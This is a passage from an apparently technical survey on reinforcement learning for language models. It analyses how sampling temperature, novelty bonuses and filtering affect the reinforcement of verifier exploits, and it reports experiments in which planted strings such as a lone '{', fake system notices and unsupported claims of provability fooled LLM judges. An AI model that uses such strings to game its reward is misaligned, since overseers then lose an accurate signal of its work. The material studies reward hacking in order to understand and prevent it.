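Zhuang and colleagues instead raised the temperature wherever the model was uncertain. Their sampler compares each token's entropy with that of recent tokens and uses the higher temperature when the entropy is near the top of the range. On the same 1.5B model, this produced the best average score but mixed results over many attempts:

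| Sampling method | Average of four benchmarks | AIME24, 256 attempts | AIME25, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 16.2% | 56.0% | 44.4% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 23.1% | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| By token entropy | 26.7% | 55.4% | 40.5% |

The method explores more during sampling, yet the trained model solved fewer AIME25 problems with 256 attempts than the base model had.

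When Zhuang and colleagues added the method to another algorithm, Archer, test performance fell sharply after about 100 steps, while the training reward stayed level with that of the temperature-1.0 run. They avoided the drop by mixing temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 evenly across tokens. Sampling can therefore cause a failure that isn't visible in the training reward, even when nobody has identified an exploit.

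They also tried giving the rollouts for a single prompt different temperatures. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 matched the best fixed temperature at first and then passed it. Even a mixture of 1.0 with four temperatures between 2.8 and 3.1 scored 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the best single temperature. The rollouts at the four higher temperatures presumably failed almost every time, so the model learned mainly from the accepted rollouts at 1.0.

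*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) objects that hand-written rules like these get no feedback from the reward. Its method trains a second policy to choose the temperature from the model's internal state. The same reward trains both policies, so if the verifier is flawed, the second policy could learn to raise the temperature where doing so produces exploits.

### Raising the temperature as entropy falls

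Training makes a model more certain, so its samples become less varied if the temperature stays fixed. An, Xie and colleagues (*POLARIS*) raise the temperature after each stage of training to restore the earlier level of diversity. They used temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1 over three stages for their 7B model, and 1.4, 1.45 and 1.5 for their 4B model. They report that this worked better than keeping the temperature constant.

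An and colleagues chose the starting temperatures by testing the models before training. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME24 was stable between 0.6 and 1.4, declined slightly up to 1.55 and then collapsed. They recommend starting training at the temperature where accuracy begins to decline. After 800 steps of RL, these ranges had shifted to higher temperatures. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found at test time that their base model got worse above temperature 1.0, while the RL-trained model stayed relatively stable. These tests measure a fixed model's accuracy at each temperature, so they don't show what the model would learn from rollouts sampled at that temperature.

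The temperature schedule can cause problems. Li and colleagues got better results by training at a low temperature and then a high one than by using a high temperature throughout, but they found that even brief continuous changes in temperature could permanently alter diversity. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' comparisons, raising the temperature by 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a linear increase, but raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps lowered accuracy.

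Raising the temperature later also recovers suppressed options only to a limited extent. If training has reduced an option's probability from 1% to 0.01%, and one alternative has the rest, a temperature of 1.5 raises it only to about 0.2%. Returning it to 1% would take a temperature of about 2, well into the range where Qwen3-4B's accuracy collapsed.

### Short exploits and long solutions

None of these experiments counted exploits, so temperature's effect on exploits has to be worked out from the sampling formula. The example below uses hypothetical numbers and assumes that every token is an independent choice between two options. The exploit depends on one decision that has a 1% probability at temperature 1, after which everything else is certain. The honest solution has 300 tokens, and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.999.

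| Temperature | One-decision exploit | 300-token solution | Solutions per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 98% | 700 |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 74% | 74 |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 39% | 18 |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 makes the exploit about twice as common and the solution about half as common. The solution becomes less common because its error rate per token rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%, and an error can occur at any of 300 tokens.

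Raising the temperature also increases the advantage each exploit receives. In a group of eight rollouts, the verifier would accept about six at temperature 1.0, each with an advantage of +0.58, and about three at 1.2, each with +1.29. An importance weight of 0.47 on the decisive token reduces the +1.29 to about +0.61. Training then reinforces each exploit roughly as strongly as at temperature 1.0, but exploits still appear twice as often.

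A higher temperature can therefore favor short exploits over long honest solutions, but the size of this effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Real tokens are correlated, and a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in a few decisions. If the whole 26% risk of failure came from one choice of method, the solution's success rate would fall only to 71% at temperature 1.2. A model that corrects its mistakes would also lose less. On the other hand, a real vocabulary has far more than two options. If the 0.1% chance of error at each token were spread evenly over 1,000 wrong tokens, a temperature of 1.2 would raise their combined probability to about 1%, and the success rate would fall to 5%.

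Some exploits need long code. If the 1% decision must be followed by 300 tokens that each have probability 0.999 at temperature 1.0, the exploit's probability rises from 0.74% at 1.0 to a peak of 0.87% at about 1.13, then falls to 0.82% at 1.2, only slightly higher than where it started. With more than about 350 such tokens, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 makes the exploit less likely. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) found comparable peaks in real rollouts by calculating which temperature would have made each one most likely. That temperature was usually well below 1.5 for rollouts sampled at 1.5 and well above 0.9 for rollouts sampled at 0.9.

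Top-p truncation can remove the effect altogether. An and colleagues describe a top-p of 1.0, which removes no tokens, as the usual default in open projects, but *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trained at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.95. If the sampler applies the 0.95 cutoff after temperature scaling, it never samples the exploit or any of the errors in the honest solution at temperature 1.0 or 1.2. The exploit's probability stays at zero until the temperature passes about 1.56, then jumps to 5%.

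## What do exploration bonuses reward?

Unlike a higher sampling temperature, an exploration bonus can make training reinforce a response just for being new or rare. The effect on exploits depends on what counts as new and on whether a response has to pass the verifier to get the bonus.

### Counting final answers

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. If something has already occurred $n$ times, its bonus is

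$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) derives this form from earlier work by Bellemare and colleagues. The first occurrence earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

Whole responses almost never repeat, so counting them would give nearly every response the full bonus. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) therefore count final answers, separately for each question. Their two models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples. Song and colleagues use almost the same formula, and they give the bonus to wrong answers too.

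They added a bonus because of a side effect of ordinary GRPO. The model's answers became less varied even on problems with no accepted response. Those problems give no gradient, but what the model learned on solved problems carried over to them. Over a whole run, GRPO solved fewer of the training problems than the untrained model did with the same number of samples.

The plain count bonus increased the number of training problems solved but didn't consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewarded too many repeat visits to wrong answers. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, for example, the bonus is positive for answers the model has sampled fewer than four times and negative for those it has sampled more than four times. Another version penalizes answers that recur within the current group, regardless of how often the model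 sampled them before. It raised the number of distinct answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems but left it at 2.3 on solved ones.

A model can also exploit the bonus itself by reasoning as usual and then writing an arbitrary new answer. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the answer's tokens from the update, so training reinforces only the reasoning.

A bonus based on answer counts treats some exploits as new but not others. A lucky guess that matches the reference answer shares its count with the honest solutions, so it gets no extra bonus. A string that an LLM judge wrongly accepts has its own count. Counts are kept separately for each question, so the string is new again the first time the model tries it on each question.

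### Prediction error and unusual hidden states

Other bonuses compare responses by the model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it predicts the next token. Random network distillation does this with two small networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its outputs. The copy is accurate on familiar kinds of input and poor on unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as a bonus:

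$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\big\lVert f^{*}(h) - f_\theta(h) \big\rVert$$

Here $h$ is the average hidden state over the response, $f^{*}$ is the fixed network, $f_\theta$ is the copy, and $d$ is the number of outputs. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, average this error over three layers of the language model. The copy keeps learning during the run, so a frequent exploit should gradually stop earning the bonus. Unlike the answer counts, the copy is shared across all questions.

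Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use a formula from linear regression instead, in a method called RepExp:

$$b_i = h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j} h_j h_j^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the responses in the group, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The bonus is large when a response's hidden state points in a direction that few others share. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same hidden state, the eighth is at right angles to it, all have length 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8, and the eighth gets 1/2. If four responses had each hidden state, all eight would get 1/5. The bonus therefore favors an exploit only while a minority of the group's responses use it, and works against it once most responses use it.

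RepExp has some of the strongest results at large numbers of attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RepExp solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version solved in 256. Across three math benchmarks, the RepExp version needed between 3.2 and 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@256. It avoided the usual loss of coverage relative to the starting model. RepExp can give its bonus to any response, whether or not the verifier accepts it.

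### Perplexity bonuses

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. A bonus can reward high perplexity in the response itself, as one by Dai and colleagues does, or it can reward reasoning that makes the final answer less surprising. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, take the second approach. For a question $x$, reasoning $z$ and an answer of $m$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, they calculate

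$$\Delta\ell = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big]$$

and add a scaled and clipped version to the reward. If the reasoning raises the probability of a one-token answer from 1% to 90%, the gap is $\log 90 \approx 4.5$ nats. An exploit that guesses the answer without any reasoning would earn almost nothing. However, reasoning that simply states the answer early would also make it predictable, however the model arrived at it.

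In this method, novelty comes mostly from a small added network that picks words such as "Wait" and raises their probability to about 50% at uncertain sentence boundaries. The bonus goes only to correct math responses in which the model wrote the promoted word. Across two models and two RL algorithms, the method scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on average than the best alternative. Part of the gain may come from extra supervision, since the added network was first trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and the other methods did not use this data.

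The same experiments cast some doubt on RepExp. On MATH, it produced less varied text and equations than plain GRPO at every sample count from 8 to 128, with the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that Tuyls and colleagues had trained. Both results can be right, because a model can solve more problems without writing more varied text. The comparison also comes from a rival team, whose settings may have suited RepExp less well.

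### Training for the best of several attempts

Instead of adding a bonus, a run can train directly for success over several attempts. The max@K objective is the expected best reward among $K$ responses:

$$\mathcal{J}_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_K)\big]$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, this is pass@k with $k=K$. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) show how to turn it into an advantage for each response in a group. They take every set of $K$ responses from the group, average the best reward over the sets that contain response $i$, and subtract the same average over the sets that don't.

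For a group of eight and $K=4$, the advantages of an accepted response are:

| Accepted responses | GRPO | Training for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.77 | 0 |

GRPO gives a passing response 2.65 times as large an advantage when it is the only success in its group as when it is one of four successes. With the pass@4 objective, the advantage is 35 times as large, and a problem provides no training signal once five responses pass. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

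This objective doesn't reward novelty, so an unusual accepted response gets the same advantage as a common one. Training hardly reinforces an exploit that appears alongside several honest solutions. But if honest solutions are very rare and the exploit is the only accepted response, it gets the full weight. That situation is most likely on the problems the objective emphasizes.

Takashiro and colleagues compared their method, MaxPO, with PKPO, an earlier method for the same objective. Averaged over five math benchmarks, MaxPO's pass@256 was 5.2% higher than PKPO's for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the Llama model, it also reduced gradient variance by 77.4%. These gains come from a better estimate of the same objective, so they don't measure the benefit of training for pass@k, although MaxPO also beat GRPO.

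### Rewarding every new response or only accepted ones

An agent can produce novelty easily without learning anything. Viteri and colleagues prove this for an artificial environment in which an agent makes one permanent choice at the start. It can find out whether an alarm will ever ring, after which its display turns off, or it can skip that information and keep a display of random digits and colors. Over 64 steps or more, every strategy that maximizes the count bonus skips the information, because the random display keeps producing rarely seen outputs. Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice.

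The proof concerns ideal strategies in a constructed environment, but a language model has an equivalent of the random display, because it can always word things differently. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when all responses could earn their bonus, because the model could raise its reward "simply by generating novel garbage". They now give the bonus only to responses that the verifier accepts.

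A count bonus that goes only to accepted responses can still reward an accepted exploit. Suppose a group of eight responses contains three honest accepted answers of a kind that has occurred three times before, one accepted exploit of a kind that has never occurred before, and four failures. With a bonus weight of 0.1, each honest answer has a reward of $1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.05$, the exploit has 1.10 and each failure has 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.531, so the exploit's advantage is about 1.07 and each honest answer's is about 0.98. Without the bonus, all four accepted responses would have an advantage of 1.0.

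That difference is modest, and it shrinks as the exploit becomes familiar. The bonus has a much larger effect in groups where all eight responses fail or all eight pass. The table also includes these groups, again with one new exploit and seven responses of a kind that has occurred three times. The last column assumes that the failures in the mixed group are equally familiar.

| Group | Response | No bonus | Bonus for accepted responses | Bonus for all responses |
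|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four accepted | New exploit | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Four accepted | Honest answer | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| All rejected | New exploit attempt | 0 | 0 | 2.65 |
| All accepted | New exploit | 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

In the uniform groups, responses differ only in their bonus, and GRPO scales that difference up when it divides by the standard deviation. A bonus weight of 0.01 would give the same advantage of 2.65 as a weight of 0.1. A failed exploit attempt can therefore get as large an advantage as the only correct solution in a group, just because it is new. If only accepted responses can get the bonus, failed attempts no longer benefit, but a new exploit on an easy problem still does.

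Implementation details can remove both effects. Song and colleagues add their bonus after the division, so a bonus with a weight of 0.1 stays small. In the versions that subtract a baseline, they also set the bonus to zero when all answers in a group are correct. DAPO discards groups in which all responses pass or all fail, and Punjwani and Goldblum build on DAPO. In these set-ups, groups with both passing and failing responses are more relevant, and there the bonus makes little difference to an exploit that the verifier already accepts.

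A bonus given only to accepted responses can still increase the variety of rejected ones. When Punjwani and Goldblum trained Qwen3-1.7B with their bonus, the average number of distinct final answers per AIME24 problem rose from 8.9 before training to 12.6 with a bonus weight of 0.5, and to 23.6 with a weight of 2. Each problem has only one correct answer, so nearly all of the additional answers were wrong. A bonus for accepted responses could likewise make a model try more exploits that fail.

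### Does effective entropy separate useful variety from useless variety?

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, argue that ordinary entropy terms mostly encourage varied mistakes, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. They propose effective entropy, which leaves out rejected responses:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{o} r(o)\,\pi(o)\log\pi(o)$$

Here $\pi(o)$ is the probability of the whole response $o$, and $r(o)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The method, VEPO, adds this quantity to the GRPO objective with a weight of 0.0001. The added term pushes up the probability of each accepted response in proportion to $-(1+\log\pi(o))$, so less probable responses get a stronger push.

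The math results support the claim. Averaged over six benchmarks, VEPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 48.4% to 50.6% for a 1.5B model and from 58.9% to 61.1% for a 7B model, with similar gains on all three training seeds. Fu and colleagues also compared the variety of correct solutions. They took 441 MATH500 problems that both versions of the 7B model had solved at least eight times, drew eight correct solutions per problem from each version, and grouped them by strategy. The VEPO version averaged 2.68 strategies per problem and the GRPO version 2.31, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.50 for the difference. Higher accuracy can't explain this result, because the comparison used the same number of correct solutions from each version. In a separate blind check, about 93% of the correct answers from each method had sound reasoning, so the extra variety didn't come from worse arguments.

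However, the formula counts a response as valid whenever the verifier accepts it. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it doesn't help exploits that the verifier rejects, but it does count accepted exploits as useful variety. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that false acceptances can encourage incorrect outputs. When they added 10% false positives to the verifier, accuracy on the 1.5B model fell to 46.8% for GRPO and 48.8% for VEPO, so VEPO kept most of its lead.

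This test provides little evidence about exploits because its noise had no pattern for the model to learn, whereas an exploit gets through the verifier repeatedly. Fu and colleagues note that their formula for the effect of noise doesn't apply when errors depend on the response.

Their analysis of the ideal solution suggests that a systematic flaw would be worse. In theory, the best policy under VEPO spreads its probability evenly over all accepted responses. If a response can pass by replacing the tests, the rest of its code can be almost anything, so accepted exploits may far outnumber honest solutions. Most of the probability would then fall on exploits. Fu and colleagues make the same argument against ordinary entropy. Real training stops far from this ideal, and the push from effective entropy was typically only 15% to 18% as large as the push from GRPO.

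In practice, the length of an exploit probably matters more. VEPO uses the log-probability of the whole response, which falls with every token. An honest 500-token solution averaging −0.25 per token has a log-probability of −125 and gets a push of 124. A one-token exploit with a probability of 0.1% gets a push of only 5.9, so VEPO pushes the honest solution about 21 times as hard. Fu and colleagues also tried dividing by response length and got nearly the same scores, but that version would push the exploit about 24 times as hard as the honest solution.

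### A separate explorer and student

Punjwani and Goldblum's paper, from October 2026, keeps the bonus away from the final model. Their method, ExpDis, trains one copy of the model as an explorer, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{accepted}] + r_{\text{length}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or −1, $b$ is the random-network bonus, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $r_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty for responses near the length limit. They then filter the explorer's responses, fine-tune a separate student on those that remain, and train the student with DAPO and no bonus. The process can use several explorers at once and repeat over several rounds, each starting from the previous student.

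They compared this with ordinary DAPO and with DAPO plus the same bonus, using 300 RL updates in each case. The table gives average scores on five math benchmarks, with one attempt and with 64:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
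| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO lowered single-attempt accuracy by about half a point on each model and didn't improve scores with 64 attempts. It also pushed scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following below the starting model's. These drops were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum suspect they would grow in longer runs. They argue that a math reward can't detect or repair such losses.

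ExpDis beat even DAPO with four times as many updates, which scored 47.3% and 76.2% on the smallest model. Versions of ExpDis with other bonuses, based on nearest neighbors or a variant of the RepExp formula, also beat DAPO. On AIME24, the full method scored 52.8%, but removing either filtering or the student's own RL lowered the score to slightly below DAPO's 50.1%.

The novelty bonus also tended to reduce the explorers' reasoning faithfulness, a measure of whether the reasoning in a response supports its final answer. This measure is the closest the experiments come to measuring exploits, because the verifier accepts correct answers that lack supporting reasoning and may be guesses. The decline was mild by the final round and largely absent in the students.

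The filter wouldn't reliably stop an exploit that the verifier accepts. A response passes if its final answer is correct, it finishes within a token limit, and it contains no repetition loops. None of these conditions depends on how the model reached the answer. The filter then keeps only the shortest passing response for each problem, which removes exploits longer than an honest solution but selects shorter ones.

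Suppose 1% of an explorer's accepted responses use a short exploit, and the filter chooses among 16 accepted responses per problem. About 15% of problems would have at least one exploit among the 16, and if the exploit is always the shortest response, 15% of the student's fine-tuning examples would be exploits. The student would then begin RL already writing the exploit fairly often, much like the models that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on exploit strings. Removing the novelty bonus then wouldn't help, because the ordinary reward for accepted responses would be enough to reinforce the exploit.

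## What decides which exploit is reinforced first, and when?

An exploit can start to spread only once the model has sampled it and the verifier has accepted it. How soon that happens depends on how often the model writes the exploit, how many rollouts the run draws and how often the verifier accepts the exploit. Multiplying these numbers predicts which exploit will spread first, and the best available experiment supports this prediction.

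### From propensity to exposure

Propensity is the share of the starting model's rollouts that show a given exploit pattern. If it is one in 10,000, a run with 256 rollouts per step samples 0.0256 exploits per step on average, so the first one should appear after about 39 steps. With 1,024 rollouts per step, it should appear after about 10 steps.

These figures are averages, and the actual waiting time is random. At 256 rollouts per step, about half of all runs would sample the exploit by step 27, but one in twenty wouldn't have sampled it by step 117. Runs with identical settings can therefore differ by dozens of steps in when they first sample the exploit, which is the earliest it can affect training.

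The verifier's false-positive rate is the share of cases in which it accepts the pattern. If it accepts the exploit half the time, the average wait for the first reward doubles to 78 steps. Exposure combines all three quantities:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat{p}$ is the measured propensity and FPR is the false-positive rate. The result is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training, which is 0.0128 in this example.

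Lyu and colleagues proposed that the pattern with the highest exposure is reinforced first. Exposure depends on both how often the model writes the pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepts it, so a pattern that the model never writes or the judge always rejects is not reinforced. Drawing more rollouts multiplies every pattern's exposure by the same factor, so on this account it should make exploitation start earlier without changing which exploit comes first.

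### Testing the prediction with planted exploits

The model in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely writes exploits. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the combined exposure of all 14 exploit families would have been below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by exploit strings.

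Lyu and colleagues made three versions of the starting model. Each string made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third, regardless of how easily it fooled any judge. This separates the model's tendency to produce a string from the string's ability to fool a judge. The two might otherwise be correlated, for example if judges are lenient towards a format the model already tends to produce. Before RL, they measured each string's false-positive rate on 471 problems and each family's propensity in 4,000 samples per starting model and difficulty level.

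The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Four judges were tested on hard and easy problems with all three starting models (24 runs), and the other three on hard problems only, also with all three models (9 runs). The remaining 3 runs had no planted exploits. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and the table shows how well different scores predicted it. The last column is the chance that a score ranks a pattern the model later exploited above one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

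| Score | First exploit predicted, out of 12 runs | Ranking accuracy, 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's error rate on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. A judge's accuracy on the model's normal answers was a misleading guide to how well it resisted exploitation. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on these answers, compared with 93.3% for its base model, but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the base model. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the base model in one.

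Planting 14 exploits at once is an unnatural test, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six experiments with only two exploits, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which one exploit was more common and the other fooled the judge more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

| Planted exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
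| Claim that an advanced method confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Unsupported claim that the answer is provable | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | None |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Unsupported claim that the answer is provable | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | None |

The exploit with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. In the first two pairs it was the more common exploit, and in the last pair it was the one that fooled the judge more often.

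Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases. They trained a starting model only if its top exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's, and they dropped one pair because its ranking was too uncertain. The runs therefore don't show how well exposure predicts which exploit is reinforced first when the top two exposures are close. The 12 successes in the main runs also come from only three starting models.

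The balance between the two factors may differ in ordinary training, because natural propensities could differ by many orders of magnitude, while the planted shares differ by a factor of about 13. If they do, the order in which models find exploits that a judge accepts reasonably often would depend mostly on propensity.

### Why exploitation took hold only on hard prompts

In the main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take hold.

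The main reason is GRPO's comparison within each group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage, calculated with the sample standard deviation, of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

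But the judge also rejects the exploit some of the time, and those attempts count against it. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage of writing the exploit is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

An exploit gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the model's other responses. With typical acceptance rates from these runs, the formula gives:

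| False-positive rate | Hard problems, 22% accepted | Easy problems, 64% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.19 | −0.71 |
| 61% | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 90% | +1.64 | +0.54 |

An exploit that works 61% of the time earns clearly more reward than honest answers on hard problems, but slightly less on easy ones. Weighting this expected advantage by propensity predicted exploitation better than exposure alone, with a ranking accuracy of 0.993. But it can't explain every case on its own. The exploit with an exposure of 9.4 on easy problems must have fooled its judge most of the time, so it probably had a positive expected advantage, yet it didn't spread within 300 steps.

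The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which could have contributed to the difference. The gap in acceptance rates remained when Lyu and colleagues looked only at problems from one source, but they didn't train on a single-source set. GRPO's division by the standard deviation isn't the only cause, because without it an accepted exploit would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

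### Takeovers and patches

The first exploit to spread isn't always the one the model ends up with. In three of the six runs with two planted exploits, the second exploit reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

The same formula explains why. When the model mostly answers honestly on hard problems, the judge accepts about 22% of its responses, a rate low enough for many exploits to be reinforced. Once nearly every response is "{", the acceptance rate approaches 69%, the rate for "{" itself. "Thought process:", at 86%, still has an advantage, but a fake system notice that works 30% of the time would become less common.

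A more reliable exploit can take over only if the model still samples it. In one run, the exploit with the higher false-positive rate disappeared from the model's outputs before it could take over. Low entropy could therefore keep a model on an early, less reliable exploit that it might have abandoned with more varied sampling. This is an inference from how takeovers work, since Lyu and colleagues didn't vary entropy.

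They also simulated patching the judge by repeating the run with a fixed rule that rejected one exploit. In two runs they blocked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate, and the exploit that had originally come first did so again. In the other two they blocked the exploit that had originally come first. Another exploit took its place, and onset was only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

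Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs. In the fourth, it wrongly predicted a fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the model's responses overall, so the notice had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt and never spread.

### How onset depends on rarity

In the main runs, doubling an exploit's exposure roughly halved the time to onset, which Lyu and colleagues define as a sustained rise of five percentage points in wrong but accepted responses. Their fitted relation is

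$$t \approx 281 \times \text{exposure}^{-1.03}$$

An exposure of 2 gives an onset at about step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives one at about step 68. In the nine later runs where exposure correctly predicted the exploit, onset fell within the 90% window recorded before training. But the windows were wide, such as steps 44 to 153 for a predicted onset at step 82. All the runs with two planted exploits reached onset earlier than the central prediction.

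Lyu and colleagues suggest that onset requires a roughly fixed number of rewards, which a high-exposure exploit collects sooner. The plain policy gradient leads to a similar relation. It changes a pattern's logit in proportion to the pattern's probability $p$, so a rare pattern with a constant advantage grows according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx c\,p^2, \qquad t \approx \frac{1}{c\,p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is its starting probability and $c$ is a constant. Halving the starting probability then doubles the time the pattern needs to become common. If each step instead multiplied the pattern's odds by a constant factor, the time would depend only on the logarithm of $p_0$, and rarity would offer much less protection.

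Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides a comparison from a set of small company experiments. Prime Intellect, which runs a platform for RL training, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for including a particular word. It measured how many steps the word took to appear in half the responses:

| Hidden word | Responses with the word before training | Steps to 50% |
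|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Steady multiplication fits the two most common words in the table well. "Midnight" went from 1.56% to 50% in 18 steps, so its odds grew by about 26% per step on average. At that rate, "Forgotten" would take 11 steps to reach 50%, which matches the observed number. "Ocean" would take 23 steps but took 44, and "Tuesday" would take 28 but was still at 47.7% after 100. The rarer words therefore took longer than steady multiplication predicts, as the policy-gradient calculation suggests they should.

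The starting rates of the rarest words are too uncertain to establish a curve, though. All the starting rates are consistent with counts out of 640 responses, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once. If so, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a forest story. The model wrote noticeably different stories after training on "Tuesday", but fitted "copper" into its existing ones.

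Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare exploits are "just slow". The experiments don't support this for exploits much rarer than 0.16%. An exploit can be so rare that no realistic run would find it. For example, if an exploit has a one in a billion chance of appearing in each rollout, a run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts each has about a one in 78,000 chance of sampling it.

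Step counts also don't transfer between set-ups. If Prime Intellect's batch size of 128 counts rollouts, "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2. Lyu and colleagues' formula would predict onset near step 1,500, but Prime Intellect's model used the word in almost half its responses by step 100. One likely reason is the learning rate, which was 100 times higher.

Lyu and colleagues fixed the learning rate, sampling temperature, clipping limits and number of rollouts. Their runs therefore test how exposure depends on propensity and false-positive rate, but not whether quadrupling the rollouts makes onset happen four times sooner. Deng and colleagues showed in their coding runs that exposure alone doesn't determine onset when other settings change.

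### When honest reward is saturated or out of reach

In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect kept the hidden word the same ("silver") and varied how hard it was to earn the visible reward. The model had to write a short text that followed rules such as using no commas. The total reward was a weighted average of the visible and hidden rewards.

| Visible reward | Its behavior during training | Steps until half the responses used "silver" |
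|---|---|---|
| All rules must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

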